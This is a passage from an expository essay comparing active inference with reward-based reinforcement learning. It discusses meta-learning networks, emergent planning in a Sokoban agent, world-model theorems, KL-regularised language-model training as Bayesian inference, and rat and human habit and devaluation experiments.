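They tested the point by moving the reward between arms at random. Within about 16 trials, the active inference agent acquired the habit of visiting the cue first. Dynamic programming, which computes the best action for every state of the world, produced a policy of going straight to the reward, which was useless to an agent that could not tell where the reward was. When the starting place revealed the reward's location, the two methods produced the same policy.

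Like the argument for plans in the first section, this argument counts only against policies over states of the world. A policy over belief states can still send the owl to its vantage point. Friston and colleagues call this solution elegant but object that it can be intractable to compute.

They also suggest that, under active inference, no model-free habit can develop independently of goal-directed behaviour. Machines can acquire habits without ever planning, as Q-learners do. For animals, their suggestion predicts that goal-directed choice comes first and habits develop from it.

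### Reward training can produce inference

An agent with a memory can respond to its beliefs without representing them explicitly. A recurrent neural network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so its output depends on its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. After training, its connection weights can stay fixed while its internal state changes with experience. The network is still a learned mapping, but from histories to actions.

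In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used such networks in a theory of the brain. They proposed that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex by model-free reinforcement learning over many related tasks. The trained network contains a second learning algorithm, which runs in the network's activity and can adapt to a new task without changing the connections. This is called meta-reinforcement learning. In simulations of the two-step task, which psychologists use to separate model-free from model-based choice, the trained network behaved as if it were model-based. Its training was entirely model-free, so model-based behaviour in an animal doesn't show that the animal learned in a model-based way.

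In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues examined how closely such networks approach exact inference, using 14 tasks for which they could compute the ideal solution. In ten, the network predicted the next observation, and training minimised its prediction error. In the other four, it repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown payoffs, and training used only reward.

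Suppose each pull of a lever either succeeds or fails, and every probability of success is equally likely beforehand. An ideal agent needs to remember only how many times each lever has succeeded and failed. After three successes and one failure, for example, the expected chance of another success is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.67. The agent also has to weigh the benefit of choosing the lever that looks better against what it could learn from trying the other one.

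Mikulik and colleagues found that the trained networks behaved almost exactly like ideal agents, and that separate training runs converged on the same behaviour. They then trained a further network to translate the ideal agent's internal states into those of the trained network, and another to do the reverse. If both agents perform the same computation, a translated state should lead to the same action and should still match after the next observation. Both held approximately. The match between actions is stronger evidence than the match between states, which was often no worse for untrained networks, because these can also retain traces of their inputs.

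The lever experiments counter the objection that reward-based policies are belief-free. Reward training with no information bonus produced a mapping that tracked uncertainty and explored when doing so would increase reward. In effect, the network amortised the Bayes-adaptive planning described in the third section.

Training also builds its assumptions into the network. If a lever's chance of giving a reward never changes within a training episode, the ideal agent for that training adds up successes and failures. It is therefore slow to notice a broken lever, like the counting agent in the first section. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes the related point that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. An explicit model with the same assumptions would make the same mistake, but its designer could add the missing hidden state without retraining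 a policy.

### A planner inside a model-free network

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, requires much more planning than choosing between two levers, because the player cannot pull a box back and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained recurrent networks to play it by model-free reinforcement learning. The networks had no explicit model of the game, yet they played well and solved more puzzles when given extra time before moving. That looked like planning, but learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

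In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this kind. The network had three layers, updated its internal state three times per move, and played on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. The researchers counted a system as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

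They first trained probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto a square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. Both did far better than classifiers given only the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself.

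Across the whole board, the probes' predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles, a short route appeared first and was replaced by a longer one when the short route was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra updates, as expected if the network was refining a plan.

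The final experiment tested whether these plans controlled behaviour. Bush and colleagues designed 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered the activations for particular squares, so that those on the short route represented "never" and others represented the first step of the long route. When they altered the third layer, the agent solved the puzzle by the long route in 98.8 per cent of walking cases and 80.6 per cent of pushing cases. With random alterations of similar size, it did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The effect on pushing was weaker in the first layer, where the agent took the long route in 56.2 per cent of cases, compared with 31.5 per cent under random alterations.

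This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it rests mainly on examples of routes that changed. The network's structure also suited the task, since each part of its internal state corresponded to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they did not settle whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

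The two-way search resembles the forward and backward messages of planning as inference, but this does not show that the network performs Bayesian inference, because the probes read out routes rather than probabilities.

### Must a flexible agent contain a model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions a sufficiently flexible policy must encode its environment's transition probabilities. Their agent takes its history and a goal as input and outputs an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

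The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the state fully and must not choose at random. It must also be competent, which means that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

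√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet with probability 0.7. If the agent grooms first, it succeeds if the next ten presses yield at most six pellets, and if it sniffs first, it succeeds if they yield more than six. A perfect agent sniffs, because more than six pellets has probability 0.65. If the dividing line moves up to seven, the agent grooms, because at most seven pellets has probability 0.62. Its first action changes when the line reaches seven out of ten, so an observer who has never seen the lever work can estimate its probability as 0.7.

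For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 can have an error of at most 0.07. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, has a similar limit if n is about 1,000. Relative to an event's probability, the limit is looser for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the first agent's error can be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

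Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The result does not apply to agents with short horizons. Richens and colleagues proved that when goals concern only the next step, an agent can be optimal for all of them and still reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities. Its choices show which action is more likely to succeed, but not how likely each is to succeed. The theorem also does not cover an agent with a single fixed goal, such as a Q-learner that has learned only to press for food.

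The theorem also does not establish that the agent uses the model. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions, although it makes no predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. In the theorem, having a world model means only that someone could recover the probabilities from the policy.

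Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this result removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The first claim follows if "model-free" means lacking this information. The second is less convincing, because model-free training may still be a practical way to acquire the information, as it was for the Sokoban network.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two halves of an either-or goal already achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. It also holds when the agent cannot fully see the state, but only for goals about the true state of the world.

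An agent may then achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The active inference agents in the third section had preferences over observations, so this extension does not guarantee that a policy serving those preferences would encode the hidden states.

### Active inference without a transition model

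*Distributional Active Inference*, first released in January 2026, omits the transition model that most active inference agents use. It builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of its future return instead of only the average. A lever that always gives a reward of 1 has the same average as a lever that gives 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, but their distributions differ.

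The derivation starts from a free energy objective for an agent with an encoder that compresses observations into hidden states and a transition model that predicts the next hidden state. These two parts always appear together in the objective, so the method merges them into a single learned function of the current state and action. It also makes the probability of preferred futures proportional to the exponential of their return. The agent can then learn the return distribution from transitions it has experienced, correcting its estimates much as Q-learning does.

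The benefit should come from treating similar states alike. The researchers tested this on a grid whose two visible coordinates hid a single coordinate that determined the reward. As the grid grew, the new method kept finding the reward, while a model-based learner and an ordinary distributional learner did not. The methods performed similarly on large grids when no single hidden coordinate determined the reward.

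It is debatable whether the result is still active inference. The derivation replaces the agent's predicted observations with its preferred ones, and the authors argue that this makes observations independent of hidden states. The information gain then disappears, and an action's score measures only how well its expected outcomes match the preferences. An agent that used this score and looked one step ahead would have no reason to prefer the cue in the third section's maze. Exploration comes instead from uncertainty in the return estimates and from random noise in the actions. The method derives a learned mapping from the free energy formalism, but it drops information gain, the term that most clearly separates active inference from reward maximisation.

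### What remains of the contrast

A mapping relates an agent's inputs to its actions, and inference is one way to compute it, so both descriptions can be true of the same agent. The Sokoban network is a learned policy that plans, and the networks of Mikulik and colleagues are learned policies that update something very like a belief. Because reward training can also produce plans and beliefs, finding them in a brain would not show that the brain minimises free energy.

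The sharper difference is whether the agent's current goal enters the computation when it acts. Training fixed the Sokoban network's goal in its weights. If the targets became worthless, its input would not show this, and it would presumably keep planning excellent routes to them. A policy that takes its goal as an input could change course at once, even if it only looked up a stored answer. Similarly, if a rat stops pressing a lever after its reward is devalued, this shows that its current wants affect its choice, but not that it simulated the future. A rat that keeps pressing may still have planned its route to the lever.

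## Are the two accounts formally equivalent, and could either be refuted?

An agent that maximises reward and an agent that minimises expected free energy make the same choices under conditions that mathematicians have worked out in some detail. Outside those conditions, their choices can differ. If they never differed, no behavioural experiment could tell the two accounts apart.

### When active inference maximises reward

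The main theorems come from *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. Da Costa and colleagues started with an agent that knows the transition probabilities, sees the state, and gets a reward R(s) in each state. They turned the reward into a preference prior proportional to exp(λR(s)), where λ sets how sharp the preferences are. Nothing is hidden from this agent, so ambiguity is zero, and the expected free energy of a plan is

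G = −λ × (expected reward) − (entropy of the predicted states) + constant

Suppose a rat can go straight to a bowl worth 1, or take a path that leads with equal probability to either of two bowls worth 0.8. Leaving out the constant, the first option scores −λ and the path scores −0.8λ − 0.69. With λ at 1, the path has the lower score, −1.49 against −1, so the rat takes it, accepting less food in return for more varied outcomes. Once λ exceeds about 3.5, the rat goes to the bowl worth 1. Da Costa and colleagues proved that as λ grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy is always one with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent picks the one with the most varied future states.

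But the best plan is not always the best policy. The standard active inference scheme weights each plan by exp(−G), sums the weights of the plans that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total. Over one step, each plan is a single action, so the scheme maximises reward in the sharp limit. Over more steps it can fail because, as Da Costa and colleagues explain, the sum includes futures that the agent would not choose once it got there. In the sharp limit the best plan outweighs all the others, but the scheme can still fail because each plan is fixed in advance.

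For example, suppose a tunnel leads at random to a red or a blue chamber. In the red chamber, a rat gets a pellet worth 1 for pressing a lever and nothing for pulling it. In the blue chamber, pulling works and pressing doesn't. The rat could instead climb to a shelf, where it will find crumbs worth 0.6 whatever it does next. Entering the tunnel is worth 0.5 on average whether the rat plans to press or to pull, so an agent with very sharp preferences climbs to the shelf, where replanning can't help it. An agent with λ below about 6.9 does better. It enters the tunnel because the outcomes are more varied, makes a new plan when it sees the colour of the chamber, and gets the pellet.

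Sophisticated inference removes the problem by scoring an action in a state as

G(a | s) = (divergence of the next state from the preferences) + (average of the lowest G available in each next state)

The agent works back from the last decision. It would press in the red chamber and pull in the blue one, so the tunnel is worth 1. In the sharp limit this is backward induction, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. When the state is partly hidden, this guarantee also requires exact inference. The published version of sophisticated inference generally relies on approximations, so how closely it maximises reward depends on how good they are.

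These theorems show that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation. Conversely, *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) states that one can in theory rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm as active inference, provided the algorithm conforms to active inference's descriptive assumptions. This condition is restrictive. A model-free learner, for example, lacks the generative model that every active inference agent has.

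### A reward that depends on the policy

Away from the sharp limit, the entropy term still matters and behaves differently from a reward. If a policy takes the rat to the left arm with probability q, its expected reward is q × R(left) + (1 − q) × R(right). This is linear in q, so the best value of q is 0 or 1, unless the arms are worth the same, in which case every q is equally good.

Now suppose the rat sees where it is and its preference prior assigns probability 0.8 to the left arm and 0.2 to the right. Always going left has an expected free energy of 0.22. Going left 80 per cent of the time has an expected free energy of 0, because the predicted distribution over arms then matches the preferred one. No fixed rewards for the two arms would make this mixture better than every other policy.

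*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, July 2026) classifies active inference as a problem in which the agent minimises a convex function of how often it reaches each state and takes each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which that function is linear. In expected free energy, the terms for preferences and ambiguity are linear, and the entropy of the predicted states is the only nonlinear term.

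The slope of the curve acts as a reward. When the agent sees the state, the effective reward for reaching state s is

r(s) = log C(s) − log q(s) − 1

where C(s) is the preference for s and q(s) is the probability that the current policy reaches it. If the rat goes left 95 per cent of the time, the effective reward is −1.17 for the left arm and 0.39 for the right, so it should go right more often. At 80 per cent both are −1, and it has no reason to change.

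Milosevic and colleagues propose an algorithm that computes these rewards for the current policy, improves the policy with a step of soft reinforcement learning, and then recomputes the rewards. They prove that after K rounds the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/K. An active inference agent can therefore plan with reinforcement learning methods, but its reward changes as its policy changes.

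The result assumes that the agent's model stays fixed. If the agent refits the model to data from its own policy, the transition probabilities and preferences in the calculation may also shift. Milosevic and colleagues proved that if these shifts are smooth, there is a fixed point, meaning a policy that another round of refitting and planning would leave unchanged. They did not determine whether the agent would reach this policy or whether it is stable.

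The result also depends on scoring a whole policy from the start. Sophisticated inference instead scores one action at a time from wherever the agent is. It would give a left turn 0.22 and a right turn 1.61, and so turn left every time. A fixed reward for each action would produce the same behaviour here. The two versions of active inference therefore prescribe different actions for the rat, and only the one that scores whole policies differs from reward maximisation.

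### Rewards on belief states

The difference between the two accounts shrinks further if reinforcement learning treats the agent's belief as the state. As the third section showed, a reward maximiser that plans over its beliefs visits an informative cue without needing a bonus. Wei explains this with a definition from decision analysis, in which the value of information is the reward a decision maker would give up to have it. If food worth 1 is equally likely to be on either side, guessing earns 0.5 on average and choosing after seeing the cue earns 1, so the cue is worth 0.5. This value is never negative for an optimal agent, and it is zero if the agent has no choice left to make.

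An active inference agent also values the information itself. One can add this to a partially observed decision process by letting the reward depend on the belief, which turns it into what researchers call a ρ-POMDP. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, proved that minimising expected free energy recursively, as in sophisticated inference, is the same as maximising

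reward + 1 × information gain

in such a process. The proof requires that gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged. A medical scan meets this condition, but a biopsy does not, because it removes tissue.

If reinforcement learning may use rewards of this kind, this active inference agent is a reinforcement learner. The remaining difference is where the reward comes from. A reward for learning depends on what the agent believes, so an environment can't deliver it as it would a pellet unless it has access to those beliefs.

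Cooper and Velasquez say that the weight of 1 follows from the theory and so needs no tuning. This is less of an advantage than it seems, because they enter each task's rewards directly into the score. Choosing the units of reward therefore sets the weight, just as choosing λ does.

Their results also suggest that a weight of 1 is reasonable but not special. In a version of RockSample with eight rocks, an agent with a weight of 1 earned 19.57, compared with 11.75 for a reward-only planner that looked equally far ahead, but an agent with a weight of 5 earned 20.82. In a simulated inspection of eight components, the agent with a weight of 1 diagnosed 87.9 per cent correctly and the reward-only planner 73.0 per cent, though the reward-only planner earned more reward (−17.85 against −20.60). Both planners searched only a few steps ahead. Over a long enough horizon, an exact reward maximiser would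 earn at least as much reward as any agent with an information bonus.

### One training method, two descriptions

The training of language models gives a practical case in which both descriptions are exactly right. A language model assigns probabilities to texts. To make it more useful, developers commonly train it on a reward that predicts which answers people prefer, with a penalty for moving away from its original distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

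J(π) = E_π[ r(x) ] − β KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, r(x) is the reward for answer x, and β is the size of the penalty. The distribution that maximises J is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood that the answer is optimal.

Suppose a question has three possible answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

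| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After training, β = 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| After training, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| After training, β = 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| After training, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With β at 1, the weights are 0.60, 0.30 × e = 0.82 and 0.10 × e² = 0.74. Dividing them by their sum, 2.15, gives the posterior. Its average reward is 1.06 and its penalty is 0.30, so J is 0.77. The original model scores 0.50, and a model that always gave answer C would score 2 − 2.30 = −0.30. The gambling described in the second section doesn't arise here, because no chance event comes between the answer and its reward.

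Without the penalty, the model gives only the best answer instead of a variety of answers. Korbak and colleagues argue that this makes reinforcement learning the wrong framework for the task. They add that related methods also work well by matching a target distribution without maximising reward.

However, they also show that J is the expected value of the reward

r(x) + β [ log π₀(x) − log π(x) ]

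which depends on the policy, like the effective reward in the convex formulation. They accept that this description is correct, but object that it gives no reason for choosing that particular reward. That is a fair point about which description is more useful, but it can't show which one is true of the trained model.

The equivalence applies to the best possible result of training, which actual training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. The equivalence also concerns a prior over the model's own answers, so it doesn't show that the model has beliefs about hidden states or seeks information.

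### Either account can fit almost anything

Suppose a rat turns left on 70 per cent of trials. A soft reinforcement learner with rewards of ln 0.7 for left and ln 0.3 for right would do the same. So would an active inference agent with equal expected free energies for both turns and prior probabilities of 0.7 for the left plan and 0.3 for the right. Both models fit perfectly, but only because their parameters are derived from the observed choice frequencies.

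Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer rewards from behaviour, have studied one half of this problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if every outcome has a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal, so no single experiment can rule that reward out. Less trivial rewards are hard to recover too. In a numerical example, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) inferred a reward from the transition probabilities and complete knowledge of the optimal policy. That reward produced nearly the same policy but was not the true one, and more data from the same task would not have helped.

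Priors are the other half of the problem. Complete class theorems in statistics show that, under fairly general conditions, a decision rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, or is a limit of such rules, if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. A difference in beliefs can also have the same effect on choice as a difference in desires. A rat that favours the left arm of a maze may value the food in both arms equally but think it more likely to be on the left, with a probability of 0.6 against 0.4. Or it may think both arms equally likely to have food but value the food on the left 1.5 times as much. In both cases the left arm has 1.5 times the expected value of the right.

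Observing behaviour in a new environment can distinguish some of these explanations. A rat that presses a lever might want the pellet or like the click, and an experimenter can find out which by disconnecting one of them from the lever. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* shows more generally that behaviour in a second environment can rule out rewards that fitted behaviour in the first. But this works only if researchers keep the same reward, or the same preferences and prior, from one experiment to the next, because neither account can fail if they fit new ones each time.

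### What experiments can test

A principle specifies what a system optimises, while a process theory also specifies what quantities an animal represents, how it updates them, and how its choices follow from them. The free energy principle and the reward hypothesis are principles. Q-learning is a process theory, and so is an active inference scheme with a particular generative model and set of preferences.

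Friston says in *If I Exist I Have Adapted* (The Montreal Review) that the free energy principle is not a theory. Hohwy (2020) notes in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle* that the principle can seem unfalsifiable, which may make it tempting to set it aside and study process theories instead. Andrews (2021) thinks, in *The math is not the territory*, that both supporters and critics have largely misjudged the principle, including critics who fault it for not producing falsifiable predictions. It seems reasonable to judge a principle by the process theories it leads to, but a successful process theory supports the principle only if rival principles would not have led to the same theory.

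The neuroscientist Stephanie Palmer gives an example of the comparison this requires in The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*. She and her colleagues had found that cells in the retina carry about as much information about the future as is theoretically possible, which agreed with her theory, but reviewers were hostile. The finding became much easier to publish after she tested a standard model of the same cells and it fell short of the limit, because this showed that the textbook account didn't predict the same thing.

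Process theories on both sides make at least four kinds of commitment that experiments can test.

| Commitment | Who makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices change as soon as an outcome loses its worth | Model-based reinforcement learning, and active inference without a habit | The animal keeps working for food it no longer wants |
| Information has value in itself | Active inference, and reinforcement learning with an information bonus | The animal gives up nothing for information it cannot use |
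| Choices reflect degrees of uncertainty | Any agent that plans over belief states | Choices depend only on which state is most probable |
| The brain carries particular signals | Each process theory that assigns its quantities to brain activity | The signal is missing, or tracks something else |

The first commitment separates agents that use current preferences from those that use stored values, so it does not distinguish between the two accounts. How the animal behaves after tasting the devalued food may be more informative, because the two kinds of habit described in the last section then produce different behaviour.

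Da Costa and colleagues point out that exploration is consistent with reward maximisation when it helps an agent gain more reward later. The second test must therefore use information that has no such benefit. Before its last choice, a pure reward maximiser should give up no reward for information that can't affect that choice. An active inference agent with λ = 2 should still give up to 0.35 units of reward to learn the result of a coin toss, if its model includes the coin. Researchers therefore have to specify the model and estimate λ beforehand. Otherwise, they could explain away a failed prediction by removing the coin from the model.

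A test for graded uncertainty needs cases where the most probable state stays the same but its probability changes. If a pellet is worth 1 and the effort of a press subtracts 0.7, a rat should press when the probability that the dispenser is full is 0.82, but not when it is 0.6. A rat that acted only on its best guess would press both times. The reward-trained networks in the last section also tracked uncertainty, so a positive result would count against belief-free learners but not against reinforcement learning as a whole.

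A reward prediction error in the brain would also be ambiguous evidence, though many people would take it to support reinforcement learning. Q-learning requires such a signal, but the convex formulation of active inference produces one of the same form. The difference is that the effective reward in active inference includes −log q(s), so it is higher in places the animal rarely visits. For the same pellet, it would be ln 9, about 2.2, higher in an arm the rat visits 10 per cent of the time than in one it visits 90 per cent of the time. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter would have to vary how often the animal visits a place while keeping the food and the animal's expectation of it the same.

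## Do animals and people act from stored habits or from a model?

Psychologists argued about habits and internal models decades before Q-learning existed. In the first half of the twentieth century, many held that learning only strengthens connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensations to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman thought that rats learned more than this, and he tested whether they learned without food as reinforcement.

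### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze of 14 junctions, once a day. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11. Ormrod (2008) notes that the two groups without food improved somewhat. Once the third group began to find food, it did even better than the first. The second group, the control, had just as much practice, so practice alone could not explain the third group's sudden improvement.

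A simple Q-learner would gain nothing from ten days without reward, because all its stored values would stay at zero. The first pellet would raise only the value of the last turn, the second would also raise the value of the turn before it, and so on. With one run a day, the value of the food would not reach the first junction until the 14th rewarded run, whereas the real rats needed only a few. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats' behaviour hardly showed what they had learned until they had a reason to use it.

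The unfed rats may still have had some reward, since reaching the end probably meant getting out of the maze. A model-free learner could have stored small values for the right turns from this weak reward. But it is hard to see why such small values would make these rats outperform the ones that had been fed all along.

Tolman went further and argued that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. In 1946, he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths spread out like the rays of the sun. Of the 53 rats whose choices they counted, 19 took the path that pointed towards the food. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments of this design with rats, monkeys and people, including the original. Subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments.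 In 32 per cent, they favoured paths next to the old route.

The original experiment also had a lamp behind the food, and Tolman's scoring left out six paths that led away from it. In later studies, people who took the shortcut were mostly heading for a visual cue. The sunburst maze is therefore poor evidence that rats can work out a route they have never taken. Latent learning requires less, because a rat would show it even if it had learned only which junction follows which turn and knew nothing about paths it had never entered.

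### The overtrained rat

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the devaluation test behind the example of the lever and the spoiled food. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The experimenters then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods. Rats that had learned to avoid the earned food pressed the lever less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food. Illness alone could not explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

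The test delivered no food, which De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* prevents further learning. Otherwise, a rat that tasted the spoiled food after pressing would slow down even if it had no model.

In Adams's 1982 study, rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once the food was devalued, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. The effect of extra training is less certain than textbooks suggest. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that experimenters have not always replicated it, even in rats.

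### Can training give people habits?

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same shift in people. Their participants spent either one day or three days pressing keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues then failed in five experiments to produce habits through extra training. Two of the experiments used shocks or loud noises that participants could avoid, one told participants which outcomes still counted, and two closely copied Tricomi's. In the second copy, the one-day group made about 2,100 presses in training and the three-day group about 11,400. The one-day group then cut its pressing for the unwanted snack by 1.1 presses per second and the three-day group by 1.65, so the group with more practice adjusted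 at least as well.

Two more replication attempts also found no effect of training. One was run at several sites, and the other used a brain scanner, as Tricomi's study had. In both attempts, most participants in both groups hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation. The two teams suggested that the task forms habits so fast that one day of training is enough.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack. A person who feels full can still collect popcorn for later. The researchers therefore used money as the reward, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money instead of earning them money. Among 107 students, the amount of training again made no difference to how much participants cut their pressing. When the researchers sorted participants by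 how far they adjusted, 40 of the 52 with three days of training fell into the more flexible group, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. If anything, this is the opposite of the expected effect, since overtraining should make people less flexible.

Participants who still liked the devalued outcome adjusted their behaviour less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the two earlier datasets. Some apparent habits were therefore probably cases where people still wanted the outcome, but correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

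Researchers can also test for habits by changing what an action does instead of what its outcome is worth. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. Participants with three days of training cut their pressing as much as those with less training.

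People may form habits but override them when they have time to think. In some experiments, participants reverted to a trained response when they had to respond very quickly but responded correctly when they had longer. But *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) found that time pressure gave different results in a devaluation test than in a test that assigned new responses to familiar cues. The study had no group with little training, so it could not show that practice caused the errors.

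People do have habits, such as driving to work by mistake on a day off, but the failures mean that nobody has a reliable way to turn a goal-directed action into a habit in a healthy person within a few days. This matters for theories that treat the change as a basic fact to be explained.

### Trusting the less uncertain system

In the most influential of these theories, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs a model-free learner and a model-based planner side by side. Each estimates the values of actions and how uncertain those estimates are, and the system with the less uncertain estimates controls the choice.

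Planning makes better use of scarce experience, because a single discovery about the food changes the value of every route that leads to it. Stored values improve more slowly. But planning requires a long calculation, and the approximations at each step add error that practice does not remove. As a toy example, suppose that after n presses the variance of the stored value is 4/n and that of the planned value is 1/n + 0.03. After 50 presses these are 0.08 and 0.05, so the rat relies on planning. They are equal after 100 presses, and after 500 they are 0.008 and 0.032, so the rat relies on the stored value.

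If the food is then spoiled, the stored value is wrong, but its uncertainty stays low because it reflects past experience, when the value was right. The rat therefore keeps pressing.

The theory also explains why some actions stay flexible. When two actions earn two different foods, the model-free learner has more values to learn, so planning keeps its advantage for longer. De Wit and colleagues note that rats trained with such a choice remain goal-directed after extensive training. They add that most of their own tasks also offered a choice, which might be one reason they found no habits. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because their copies of Tricomi's task offered only one key at a time.

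### A choice in two steps

In 2011, Daw and colleagues introduced a task that measures both systems without waiting for habits to form. On each trial, the participant first chooses between two options, left and right. Left leads to a pink screen with probability 0.7 and a blue screen with probability 0.3, and right reverses these probabilities. The participant then chooses again on that screen and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

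The informative trials are those in which a win follows an unlikely transition. Suppose a participant chooses left, makes the unlikely transition to blue, and wins. A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the win, so it tends to choose left again. A model-based learner uses the fact that right leads to blue more often, so it tends to switch to right.

Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, give the calculation. The model-based value of going left is

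Q(left) = 0.7 × Q(pink) + 0.3 × Q(blue)

where each value on the right is that of the best option on that screen. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each screen has only one option, all values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and the model-free learner gives its first choice full credit for the outcome. After the unlikely win, Q(blue) rises to 0.75. The planner then values left at 0.575 and right at 0.675, while the model-free learner values left at 0.75 and right at 0.5.

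The table shows how strongly each learner favours repeating its first choice, measured as the value of that choice minus the value of the other. The mixture weights both sets of values equally.

| Last trial | Model-free | Model-based | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.175 |
| Rare transition, win | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.075 |
| Common transition, no win | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.175 |
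| Rare transition, no win | −0.25 | +0.10 | −0.075 |

Daw and colleagues found a mix of model-free and model-based behaviour. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a model-free learner, but the effect was larger after a common transition than after a rare one, which requires knowledge of the transitions. Many later studies found the same pattern, and researchers used estimates of how much people relied on each strategy to study conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder and gambling.

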